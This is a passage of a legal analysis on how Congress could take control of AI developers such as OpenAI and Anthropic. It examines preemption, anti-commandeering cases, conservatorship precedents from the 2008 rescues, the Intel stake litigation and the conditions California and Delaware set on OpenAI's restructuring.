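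Justice Thomas, dissenting in part, argued that American courts had long treated a state's suits to enforce general laws against business corporations as part of visitation. He would have let the regulator bar both the subpoenas and the suits. Congress sided with Scalia in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which confirmed that state attorneys general may sue national banks to enforce applicable laws.

Visitation began as the church's supervision of its own institutions, and the founders of charities had a similar right to check that their gifts were used properly. A clause protecting the OpenAI Foundation from "visitorial powers" would therefore clearly stop a state attorney general from inspecting its books at will. The attorney general could still sue under an ordinary law, such as one against consumer fraud.

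Suits alleging that a charity's directors have abandoned its purpose are harder to classify. The purpose comes from the charity's own charter, so enforcing it resembles the work of a college's visitor, who, Thomas noted, dealt only with "offences against the private laws of the college." But Scalia relied on Justice Story's opinion in the Dartmouth case, which distinguished a visitor's powers from a court's general power to redress grievances and fraud. Story also thought that when a founder put a charity in the hands of incorporated trustees, the trustees became its visitors. On Story's account, an attorney general who sues over a breach of charitable trust is not acting as a visitor, so the suit could go ahead.

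Story's account is probably the better one, so the word "visitorial" would not protect a charity's directors from the suits they have most reason to fear. Congress would have to name those suits in the statute, because a federal agency could not reliably fix the problem by regulation. The Court still deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes in *Cuomo*, but it stopped doing so in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

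### Murphy and the anti-commandeering rule

Under the *anti-commandeering rule*, Congress may not order states to pass, keep or enforce laws. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that made states either regulate radioactive waste disposal as Congress wished or take ownership of the waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a requirement that local police run background checks on gun buyers.

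Congress had required states to act in both cases, so Walker thought a prohibition was different. The Court rejected that distinction in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal law forbade most states to authorize sports betting. New Jersey repealed some of its own prohibitions to allow betting at casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, saw no difference between making a legislature pass a law and stopping it from passing one. He compared the ban to posting federal officers in state legislatures to prevent votes. Six other justices joined his central holding, according to the Congressional Research Service.

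The leagues also argued that the ban was ordinary preemption. Alito replied that a federal law can preempt state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress (the Supremacy Clause is not itself such a power) and regulates private actors rather than states. The betting ban gave casinos and gamblers no federal rights and placed no duties on them, so Alito could read it only as a "direct command to the States" (quoted by SCOTUSblog).

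Some valid federal statutes look like commands to the states. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, is worded as a ban on state enforcement. Alito explained that courts should look at what such a statute does rather than how it is phrased. The act regulates private actors because it gives airlines a federal right to run their businesses free of certain state laws.

*Murphy* left an exception for evenhanded laws, which set the same rules for states and private parties that do the same thing, as Carolina Academic Press notes. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court used this exception to uphold a requirement that anyone seeking to remove a Native American child from the family first try to keep the family together. The exception applied because the requirement covered private parties as well as state agencies.

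### Rewriting "No State shall have authority"

After *Murphy*, the government cannot defend section 1885b just by arguing that it prohibits state action rather than commands it. The government would have to show that the section really protects private companies, as the airline law does.

It could do so quite easily for three of the four items. If a state may not demand information from a provider, or punish or sue it for refusing, the provider in effect has a right to keep quiet. The ban on investigating is more doubtful. A state attorney general could investigate by interviewing former employees, reading published documents or holding a hearing, without requiring anything of the provider. Forbidding that does not obviously give the provider a right to do anything, and looks more like an instruction to the state about how to use its own staff.

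An immigration statute, 8 U.S.C. 1373, raised a similar problem. It forbids states and cities to stop their officials from sharing information with federal immigration authorities. A brief against the federal government in *United States of America v. State of California et al* argued that *Murphy* made the statute unconstitutional because it too is a prohibition directed at governments. Federal trial judges in Philadelphia and Chicago accepted that argument in 2018.

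The government might still save all of section 1885b by arguing that its overall purpose is to protect companies, or that states have no business investigating federal intelligence work in any case. A drafter starting afresh has no need to run the risk. Each item can become a right of the company:

| Under the 2008 law, a state may not | Rewritten as a right |
|---|---|
| Investigate the alleged assistance | A developer may refuse to answer a state's questions about its work under a federal order |
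| Require disclosure of information about it | A developer may withhold that information, whatever state law requires |
| Impose an administrative sanction for it | A developer may carry out a federal order free of any sanction under state law |
| Sue to enforce a demand for disclosure | A developer has a complete defense to a state's suit for that information |

The National Bank Act already has this form, since it is worded in terms of what a bank shall not "be subject to." Congress would need to choose carefully who holds the rights. The OpenAI Foundation controls a developer but arguably is not one, so the statute should name charities that control developers, along with directors and officers.

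The first right in the table is narrower than the 2008 ban, because the state could still question other people. If Congress wanted to prevent leaks through former employees, it could forbid everyone, including state officials, from obtaining or disclosing specified technical secrets. That rule would have a good chance of falling within the exception for evenhanded laws.

The rule might be weaker in wartime. In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), the Court let a veteran sue a state agency for damages under a federal employment law, reasoning that the states gave up their immunity where Congress is building and maintaining the armed forces. Government lawyers could argue that the states also gave up any right to resist orders about military AI. But *Torres* concerned immunity from lawsuits, and the history does not especially help them. The Court observed in *Printz* that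 President Wilson asked, rather than commanded, state governors to help run the draft in the First World War. The Court does not appear to have narrowed *Murphy* since 2018, for military laws or any others.

### Why Congress cannot order Delaware to approve a charter amendment

Suppose a control statute gave the Treasury two seats on Anthropic's board, contrary to the company's charter. In Delaware, a charter amendment normally needs board and shareholder approval and takes effect when the company files it with the secretary of state. Congress could not order the secretary to accept a filing that state law did not allow, or order the legislature to change that law. It also could not order a state attorney general to agree to such a change, which matters for OpenAI because two states have attached conditions to its structure. In *Hopkins*, Wisconsin complained that Congress had bypassed its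 consent, and forcing a state to consent would be a greater intrusion.

The Court refused in *Printz* to weigh the size of the burden against the importance of the federal goal, so it makes no difference that a clerk can accept a form in a few minutes.

Congress can get much the same result by regulating the company. It could let the Treasury appoint two directors regardless of the charter and require the company to treat them as full members of the board. The federal rule would override the charter on file in Delaware, which would then be out of date. Judges on Delaware's Court of Chancery would have to apply the federal rule because the Supremacy Clause expressly binds state judges. The anti-commandeering rule protects state legislators and executive officials from federal orders, but it does not let state courts ignore valid federal law.

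An accurate public charter would still be useful to investors and lenders, and Delaware might cooperate. Section 303 of its corporation law already lets a company file a charter amendment made under a federal bankruptcy plan without a vote by directors or shareholders. Congress could offer states money to pass a similar law for AI developers. It could also let states keep regulating developers only if they respected federal orders. The Court accepted a similar condition for energy regulation in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982).

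### Presidential requests and informal deals

A president might avoid these difficulties by asking for cooperation or making a deal with a company, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows why neither would displace state law.

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that a treaty gave him the right to have Mexico's consulate notified of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President Bush then issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the ruling. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised the issue too late under state law.

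Texas won six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the international court's ruling bound the United States internationally, and that the president had compelling reasons for wanting to comply. But he held that the treaties did not make the ruling enforceable in American courts without an act of Congress, and that the president could not make it enforceable by memorandum.

A president who asks OpenAI to delay a model would usually have a weaker case than Bush had, because no treaty would be involved. The executive order of June 2026 that set up voluntary access to unreleased models does not change what directors owe under Delaware law, or stop an attorney general from asking a charity's directors why they agreed. An informal agreement at the White House would not do so either. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court said that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws,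 not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials.

Formal agreements with foreign governments can have more effect. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court held that agreements with Germany and other countries on Holocaust-era claims preempted a California law that required insurers to disclose old policies. If a president reached an agreement with China on AI testing, a developer might use *Garamendi* to resist a conflicting state demand. But in *Medellín*, Roberts read that line of cases narrowly, as concerning the settlement of international civil claims.

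A signed contract with a federal agency might also help directors establish the contractor defense from *Boyle* if they had followed precise government specifications. They would have to prove that defense in court, and the state attorney general could keep asking for documents until they did.

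## 2008 onwards: shareholder suits after federal rescues

In September 2008 the federal government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and, less than two weeks later, the insurer AIG. It put the mortgage companies into conservatorship under a statute Congress had passed that July. AIG had to give up nearly 80 percent of its stock in return for an emergency loan, but no statute addressed how this affected its shareholders' rights or its directors' duties under Delaware law. Shareholders of all three companies sued, and part of that litigation lasted until 2026.

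### What the 2008 statute transferred

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and let its director appoint the agency conservator of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Under section 4617 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, the agency then acquires "all rights, titles, powers, and privileges" of the company and of its shareholders, officers and directors, as far as they relate to the company and its assets. The transfer takes effect immediately on appointment, without a vote or a state filing.

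The wording resembles that of the 1989 banking statute that Scalia discussed in *O'Melveny*. Congress used similar wording again in 2010 for large failing financial firms, in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Powers and duties of the Corporation*.

FHFA may return functions to directors on its own terms, and it did so. Fannie Mae warns investors in its annual reports that its directors owe duties only to FHFA as conservator, and need not consider shareholders' interests unless FHFA tells them to. Congress brought about this change without mentioning fiduciary duties.

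Section 4617 also lets the conservator act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency." In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court read this to mean that FHFA may do things that are bad for the company but good for the public. A control statute for AI would need similar language if Congress wanted a conservator to put national security ahead of the company's value.

As a shareholder, the OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI's operating company. A succession clause would give that power to a conservator of the company, even if the government left the Foundation itself out of conservatorship. The state attorneys general would then be supervising a charity that had lost control of its main asset. If the government put the Foundation into conservatorship too, another sentence of section 4617 would matter, because it frees the conservator from the "direction or supervision"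 of any state.

### Protection for directors who consent

Under section 4617, a company's consent is sufficient grounds for appointing a conservator. A company that objects has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the conservator, and would presumably do so through its old board. The boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consented after officials made clear that the takeover would happen with or without their consent.

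Congress protected that choice by shielding directors from liability to shareholders and creditors for "acquiescing in or consenting in good faith to" the appointment. Bank directors have the same protection under 12 U.S.C. 1821(c)(12), and directors of large financial firms have it under 12 U.S.C. 5387.

These rules are narrow. Suppose a control statute copied them, and OpenAI's board consented to a conservator after a serious accident. Shareholders could not recover damages for that consent, but the rules would not protect directors who had ignored warnings before the accident, or who stayed on at the conservator's request and sold computing capacity cheaply to a friend's company.

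The succession clause would not protect the directors either, since it changes who may sue them rather than whether they are liable. A conservator may even pursue them more determinedly than shareholders would, as the FDIC did when it sued many directors of failed banks.

The consent rules also apply only to the appointment of a conservator or receiver. They did not protect AIG's directors, who had accepted a loan under which shareholders lost most of their ownership of the company. They also would not protect a board that agreed to follow federal orders or to issue stock to the Treasury.

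### Which claims the shareholders kept

The Treasury bought preferred shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and supplied capital when they needed it. In return, the companies owed the Treasury an annual dividend of 10 percent of its investment, and they were soon drawing money from the Treasury to pay it. In August 2012, FHFA and the Treasury replaced this dividend with the *Net Worth Sweep*, which required each company to pay the Treasury its entire net worth above a fixed reserve every quarter. This meant that other shareholders would never receive a dividend. In 2013 the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion, according to FindLaw's *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, compared with $19 billion under the old terms.

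Shareholders first tried to sue for breach of fiduciary duty on the companies' behalf. In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the succession clause had transferred those claims to FHFA. The shareholders objected that FHFA was unlikely to sue over its own decision, but the court made no exception for conflicts of interest. It sent some of the shareholders' contract claims back to the trial court.

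Other shareholders argued that the sweep violated Delaware and Virginia corporate law. The Third Circuit rejected their claims in *Jacobs v. FHFA* (2018), largely because section 4617(f) forbids courts to "restrain or affect" what the agency does as conservator. The court did not rule out a suit seeking damages for breach of contract.

The Department of Justice (2020) argued in *Collins* that the succession clause prevented shareholders from challenging the sweep. The Supreme Court instead relied on section 4617(f) to reject their statutory challenge. It let them argue that FHFA's structure was unconstitutional, because they shared that right with other citizens and did not hold it as shareholders.

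Together the decisions divide the claims as follows:

| What the shareholders want | Result during a conservatorship |
|---|---|
| To recover for harm to the company | The claim passes to the conservator, even if the conservator caused the harm |
| To undo something the conservator had authority to do | Courts may not order it |
| Damages for breach of their own contract with the company | Shareholders may sue |
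| To enforce a constitutional right they share with other citizens | Shareholders may sue |

A receivership, in which the agency liquidates the company, is harsher on shareholders. Under section 4617, it ends all claims they have against the company and the agency as stockholders, except the right to payment through the receivership.

### The $812 million judgment

The contract claim that eventually reached a jury relied on the *implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing*, which bars each party to a contract from acting arbitrarily or unreasonably in a way that deprives the other of what it reasonably expected. Courts treat a company's shares as a contract between the company and its shareholders. Although Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have federal charters, the parties agreed that Delaware law applied to claims about Fannie and Virginia law to claims about Freddie.

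The first trial ended in a hung jury in 2022. A second jury found for the shareholders in 2023 and awarded them $612.4 million, and interest brought the total to $812 million. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the judgment on July 24, 2026, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026). The judgment appears to stand, though FHFA may have sought a rehearing or Supreme Court review.

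FHFA's best argument was that Congress had authorized it to act in the public interest, so shareholders had no reason to expect anything else. The court agreed that the statute could affect what shareholders expected, and the trial judge had told the jury so. But the statute gave FHFA broad discretion without specifically authorizing the sweep, and Delaware and Virginia law require a party with such discretion to use it reasonably. The jury had heard that the sweep was unprecedented and that officials pushed for it again shortly after learning that the companies' profits had exceeded the old dividend.

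The court also saw no conflict with section 4617(f), because paying damages neither undid the sweep nor stopped FHFA from imposing another. The 2008 statute let FHFA repudiate burdensome contracts within a reasonable time, which implied that the companies' other contracts remained binding.

Even so, the judgment is only about half of one percent of the government's gain. By the end of 2022, the companies had paid the Treasury $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old terms. The jury based its award on a one-day fall in the share price, and the judges refused to let one group of shareholders seek $48 billion under other theories.

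A drafter could try to prevent even this kind of suit by listing a conservator's powers specifically. If a control statute expressly let a conservator divert an AI developer's profits to public projects, shareholders could hardly call the diversion a misuse of general discretion. But they might have a stronger claim that Congress had taken their property.

### AIG and the New York Fed

On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend AIG up to $85 billion at an initial interest rate of 14.5 percent. In return, AIG had to give the government about 80 percent of its common stock, through a trust for the Treasury's benefit. AIG's only alternative was bankruptcy, and its board accepted. Two days later the board replaced the chief executive with Edward Liddy.

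AIG's largest shareholder was Starr International, led by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg. In November 2011 Starr sued the New York Fed for breach of fiduciary duty, alleging that the Fed had controlled Liddy. By then it was too late to bring Delaware claims over the original deal, so Starr challenged two later transactions. The Second Circuit describes both in *Starr International Co., Inc. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2014).

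In late 2008 a special company funded by the New York Fed and AIG bought $62 billion of assets at full face value from banks and other firms that AIG owed money to. Starr alleged that many of those firms would have accepted less, so AIG had in effect helped to bail them out.

The other transaction was a reverse stock split. The trust held preferred stock that it could convert to common stock only if AIG had enough authorized but unissued common shares. In June 2009 the common shareholders voted against authorizing more. AIG then merged every 20 issued shares into one but left the authorized number unchanged, which increased the number of unissued shares. The trust could vote on the split, which Starr said was a way around the common shareholders' refusal.

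Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the suit in 2012 for two independent reasons. Starr had not alleged enough to show that the New York Fed controlled AIG in a way that would create fiduciary duties under Delaware law. Even if such duties existed, federal law would have displaced them.

The Second Circuit affirmed for the second reason and did not consider the first. Judge John Walker, relying on *Boyle*, wrote that a Delaware fiduciary has an "unyielding" duty to serve the corporation and its shareholders. The New York Fed had to act in the public interest, and could make an emergency loan only if AIG's failure to get credit would hurt the economy. The rescue put the two duties in conflict. No statute expressly displaced Delaware law, so the court used federal common law to do so. The court did not describe any federal duty to replace the Delaware one, so Starr had no fiduciary duty to enforce.

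Starr conceded that Delaware duties could not apply while the New York Fed was using its statutory powers, but argued that the rescue had exceeded them. Walker did not think he needed to decide whether it had. This part of the ruling favors the government most, since an order without legal authority ordinarily leaves state law in place. Walker reasoned that states cannot control federal instrumentalities, a principle he took from *McCulloch*. That reasoning protects a federal body from a state-law suit, but it does not obviously protect a private company that obeyed the body's unlawful demand. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as i-law reported.

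### Who owned the claim against the government

Starr also sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. In 2015 the judge held that the government had no authority to demand AIG's stock, but he awarded nothing because the shareholders would have lost everything if AIG had gone bankrupt.

The Federal Circuit threw out even that partial victory in *Starr International v. United States* (2017). The judges reasoned that if AIG had issued stock for too little, AIG was the injured party, and its shareholders were harmed only because their shares lost value. Only the company could sue, and its board had declined to in January 2013, a month after the Treasury sold its last AIG shares.

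The Delaware Supreme Court has since moved the same way, holding in *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021) that a claim that a company issued stock too cheaply ordinarily belongs to the company.

If an AI developer's board issued stock to the Treasury under pressure, shareholders would probably have to bring a derivative suit to challenge the deal. If the government later put the developer into conservatorship, a succession clause would give the conservator that claim against the government, and the conservator could choose not to pursue it.

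### Would the AIG ruling protect an AI company's directors?

An official running an AI developer under a control statute would have a good argument based on the Second Circuit's ruling. Congress would presumably direct the official to protect national security, which could conflict with a duty to shareholders as directly as the New York Fed's public duties did. Private directors would have a much weaker argument.

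Walker found a conflict because federal law gave the New York Fed public duties. AIG's directors had no such duties, and Starr was not suing them in that case. Nothing in the opinion suggests that they stopped owing AIG loyalty when they accepted the loan. Anthropic's directors would be in much the same position if they negotiated a rescue or a federal contract. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they have to consider the public, but that duty comes from Delaware law and so gives a court no reason to displace Delaware law.

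Congress could change the answer by requiring directors themselves to put national security first. If Delaware law then required them to protect the company instead, the conflict would be much like the one in the AIG case.

It is less clear whose interests executives like Liddy must serve. The court rejected Starr's claim that the New York Fed had helped AIG's officers breach their duties, but it did not decide what those duties were. An executive whom the government had chosen for an AI company could cite the federal interest, though a court might answer that the executive still worked for the company.

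Walker also confined the ruling to "this suit" and called the 2008 crisis the direst in modern times. A court might see a similar emergency if the government took over a developer to stop a dangerous model from spreading, but it would be harder to see one in an ordinary release decision several years into a federal control program. Delaware courts do not have to follow the Second Circuit, and *O'Melveny* and *Atherton* give them grounds not to extend its reasoning.

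### The government as controlling shareholder

The rescues made the federal government the controlling shareholder of several large companies, including General Motors. *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (Kahan and Rock, 2011) examines what happens to corporate law in that situation.

Under Delaware law, if a private controlling shareholder buys something from the company, minority shareholders can make the controller prove that both the price and the process were fair, unless it used approved safeguards such as independent directors. Sovereign immunity disrupts this system when the controller is the United States. In a companion article on Delaware, Kahan and Rock explain that the government and its agents can be sued only in federal court. A plaintiff must also find a statute in which Congress has given up immunity for that kind of claim.

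None of the main waivers of the government's immunity fits a complaint that a controlling shareholder acted unfairly. The Tucker Act covers claims for money based on a contract, a federal law or the Constitution. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge unlawful agency action, but not for damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows damages for some wrongs but excludes decisions that involve policy discretion, as most decisions about a rescue would. In *Perry Capital*, the D.C. Circuit did not decide whether Congress had waived the Treasury's immunity from the shareholders' common-law claims, because section 4617(f) barred them anyway.

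Suppose the Treasury owned 60 percent of an AI developer and persuaded it to supply the Pentagon at half price. A private controlling shareholder that did the same would probably have to justify the discount in a Delaware court. Minority shareholders suing the Treasury would instead need to show a broken contract, a taking or an unlawful agency action. They could still sue the directors who approved the discount, since those directors have no immunity of their own, and the directors could end up as the only realistic defendants.

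Kahan and Rock doubted that either legal structures set up in advance or later court review would do much to control political interference. The AIG trust, for example, put trustees between the Treasury and the company but required them to vote in the Treasury's best interests. Kahan and Rock thought the remaining options were to invent new forms of accountability or get the government out quickly. *Treasury Inc*, another study of the bailouts, concludes that none of the six main theories of corporate law works adequately when the controlling shareholder has immunity.

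The government's immunity does not extend to a company whose stock it holds, so people could still sue the company, as in *Planters' Bank*.

### The suit over Intel

Federal agencies have recently acquired stakes in companies in critical minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats those deals as possible models for stakes in AI companies. A suit over the stake in Intel, a Delaware corporation, is now testing what directors owe shareholders when the government asks for stock.

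In early August 2025, President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. The two met at the White House on August 11. Later that month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," according to company notes described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). According to a summary prepared for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive. The directors approved the deal two days later, on August 22.

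The government released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, and received about 10 percent of the company's stock. The stake came without board seats, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026). Trump said publicly that the United States had paid nothing for the shares and that they were worth about $11 billion.

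Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, used section 220 to obtain internal documents and sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026. In his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), he argues that no statute authorized the government to acquire the stock, so the contract is void and the shares must be cancelled. He also accuses the directors of approving the deal under threat and without properly informing themselves. He alleges that their law firm had promised the government $100 million of free legal work, and that the contract benefited the directors personally by requiring the government to vote its shares as the board directed. He also seeks money for the directors' alleged breaches, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026).

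Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, also a defendant, moved the case to federal court in April. It used the federal-officer statute, which Tyson Foods had tried without success. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that the directors and the department moved to dismiss the suit in May. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The judge will hear arguments on December 10, 2026.

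Paisner's account of the pressure may help the directors as much as it hurts them. If officials threatened Intel's grants and customers, a loyal board could reasonably decide that giving up 10 percent of the company was the smaller loss. The argument that the directors were disloyal is stronger if they were protecting themselves, for instance if Tan gave up Intel stock to keep his job. But Tan is only one of 12 directors, and under Delaware law Paisner must show that at least half of the board could not have considered his demand impartially. Otherwise, the court will dismiss his derivative claims without deciding whether the deal was fair.

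The directors lack most of the defenses that Congress has written for companies under federal control. A consent rule like section 4617's would not cover issuing stock. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act applies only if there is an order under that act, and Shapiro had conceded that the board could refuse. The directors have to rely mainly on the business judgment rule, as an AI company's directors would if officials asked for shares in the same way.

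Paisner's claim that the contract is void does not depend on the directors' motives. If he won on that ground, a president would need new legislation to take a similar stake in an AI developer, unless an existing statute clearly authorized it.

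## 2015 to 2026: OpenAI's charitable control and the conditions set by two states

When federal officials asked Intel for stock, its directors had to consider only their duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's directors would also have to deal with a charity and two state attorneys general. They may have to do so soon, because OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5 percent stake, according to a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring.

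### From research charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and later included it in papers for California's charity registry (OpenAI, 2017). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers describes OpenAI's early history in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Elon Musk, Sam Altman and two others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that would not exist for anyone's private gain, and Musk gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

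Musk left the board in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund projects in areas such as health care and education. Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to step in. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions about OpenAI's charitable focus." But by then both attorneys general had pressed it to change the plan, and it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the new PBC.

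OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares then worth about $130 billion and a right to more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It also holds the *Class N stock*, which lets it appoint and remove the PBC's directors.

### Why both states had a say

Delaware chartered the nonprofit, so the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. They are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis.

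California's authority over OpenAI does not depend on where OpenAI is chartered. The state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) notes that the act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI could not avoid this supervision by moving its charter to Texas, as SpaceX did, unless it also moved its operations.

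### What OpenAI promised

California's conditions are in an agreement that the attorney general's office made with the nonprofit on October 27, 2025. A day later, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions. Not For Private Gain matched the paragraphs of the two documents:

| Commitment | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation controls the PBC through the Class N stock | 2 | 1 |
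| The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N stock or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors | 7 | 5 |
| On safety and security, the PBC's directors consider only the mission | 8 | 6 |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions, and can halt a release | 9, 11 | 7, 9 |
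| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or weaker Class N rights | 19 | 17 |
| Both headquarters stay in California | 1 | None |

California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state. Under paragraph 24 of its agreement, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If a federal agency were a defendant, it could try to move the case to federal court, as the Commerce Department did in the Intel suit.

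### How the promises would work under federal control

The Foundation's powers in paragraphs 2 and 7 last only as long as it holds the Class N stock. If Congress took that stock, those powers would end under the agreement's terms, even without a preemption clause. The Foundation would keep its ordinary shares and could claim compensation for the Class N stock, though a court might struggle to value the right to choose the directors of a trillion-dollar company.

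The notice rule in paragraph 19 also has a gap, because it applies only when the Foundation is going to consent to a change of control. If a control statute put a conservator in charge without asking the Foundation, there would be no consent, and arguably no duty to notify anyone. Even when the rule applies, it gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. Under paragraph 20, a notice counts only once it contains all the material facts, and including them all could be impossible if some were classified.

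More of the agreement would apply to a voluntary deal. The PBC would need the Foundation's approval to sell its models to the government, or to issue the Treasury most kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors. It might avoid paragraph 7 by issuing shares without that vote. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether the proposed federal stake would consist of new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. The Foundation's shares are charitable assets, so the attorneys general would have good reason to object if it gave them to the government for nothing.

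Paragraph 8 would bar OpenAI's directors, unlike Anthropic's, from considering shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest" besides the mission when deciding safety and security issues. They could not release a risky model to save a lucrative federal contract. Read literally, the paragraph also stops them from giving weight to American national security for its own sake, since the mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity. They could still obey a valid order, partly because defying it might lead to a seizure that left the mission worse off.

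The committee's power to halt a release conflicts more directly with federal law than ordinary fiduciary duties do, since a board can usually meet those duties while obeying an order. If the committee halted a model that the government had ordered the PBC to deploy, the company could not obey both the committee and the government. A valid order would prevail under conflict preemption, even if the control statute did not mention state law. If the committee did not act, this conflict would not arise, and the attorneys general could ask why it had not acted.

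A drafter who wanted to displace these promises expressly would need to mention agreements with states. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the airline deregulation statute did not stop customers from enforcing promises an airline had made voluntarily. California could argue that OpenAI also made its promises voluntarily. OpenAI might answer that it made them to get a regulator's approval, so they are closer to regulation than to an airline's promises to its customers.

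### The duty to keep to a charity's purpose

The Foundation's directors would owe duties to its mission even without the two agreements. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's attorney general and members of the Kirby family challenged a stock transaction by the family's foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court judged the foundation's directors by the standards of corporate law, which are more forgiving than those for trustees, and ruled in the directors' favor. But it said that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets, and that an action that clearly threatened those goals would be beyond the charity's powers.

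Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (April 2025) uses the same test to argue that OpenAI's nonprofit could not lawfully give up control of the business. OpenAI changed its plan in May, so no court had to rule on this argument.

California applied a stricter rule in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). A nonprofit corporation leased out its Los Angeles hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that its articles of incorporation committed it to running a hospital, so it could not abandon the hospital for clinics. Under this rule, a charity's directors cannot justify a change of purpose just by showing that the new purpose is worthy.

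Suppose the Pentagon asked OpenAI to reserve its best models for military use, and the Foundation's directors agreed. Under *Queen of Angels*, they would have to connect the decision to the Foundation's own purpose, which is much vaguer than running a hospital. Saying that national defense is a good cause would not be enough. They could argue that deterring a war benefits humanity, and a Delaware court might well defer to them if they had considered the question honestly.

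An ordinary defense contract, like the one OpenAI made with the Pentagon in February 2026, is therefore probably safe. Reserving the best models for one country's armed forces looks more like replacing the hospital with clinics, because most of the people the Foundation is supposed to benefit would lose access to those models.

Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings and finally dropped every reference to safety. California's agreement refers instead to the mission in the certificate of incorporation, so directors could not use a new tax form to justify a new purpose.

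The attorneys general would find such a case hard to bring because the PBC runs the models, while their authority as charity supervisors extends only to the nonprofit's board, as Not For Private Gain told them in May 2025. They would have to show that the Foundation's directors had misused their own powers, for example by failing to halt a release or remove a PBC director. That would be very hard if a valid federal order had left the Foundation no choice. They would have a better case if the Foundation had accepted an order of doubtful validity without taking legal advice.

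### Are the conditions strong enough?

Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the states to reject the restructuring. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that the OpenAI organizations had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) was less hostile, calling the result a substantial improvement on the original plan. Its main concern was that the Foundation and the PBC have almost the same board members. By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also served on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. California's agreement required a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026, but the Foundation had not yet named one in September.

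This overlap would be a serious weakness in a confrontation with the government. Many of the people who received a federal order as directors of the PBC would also decide, as directors of the Foundation, whether to resist it, so officials would need to persuade or frighten only one group.

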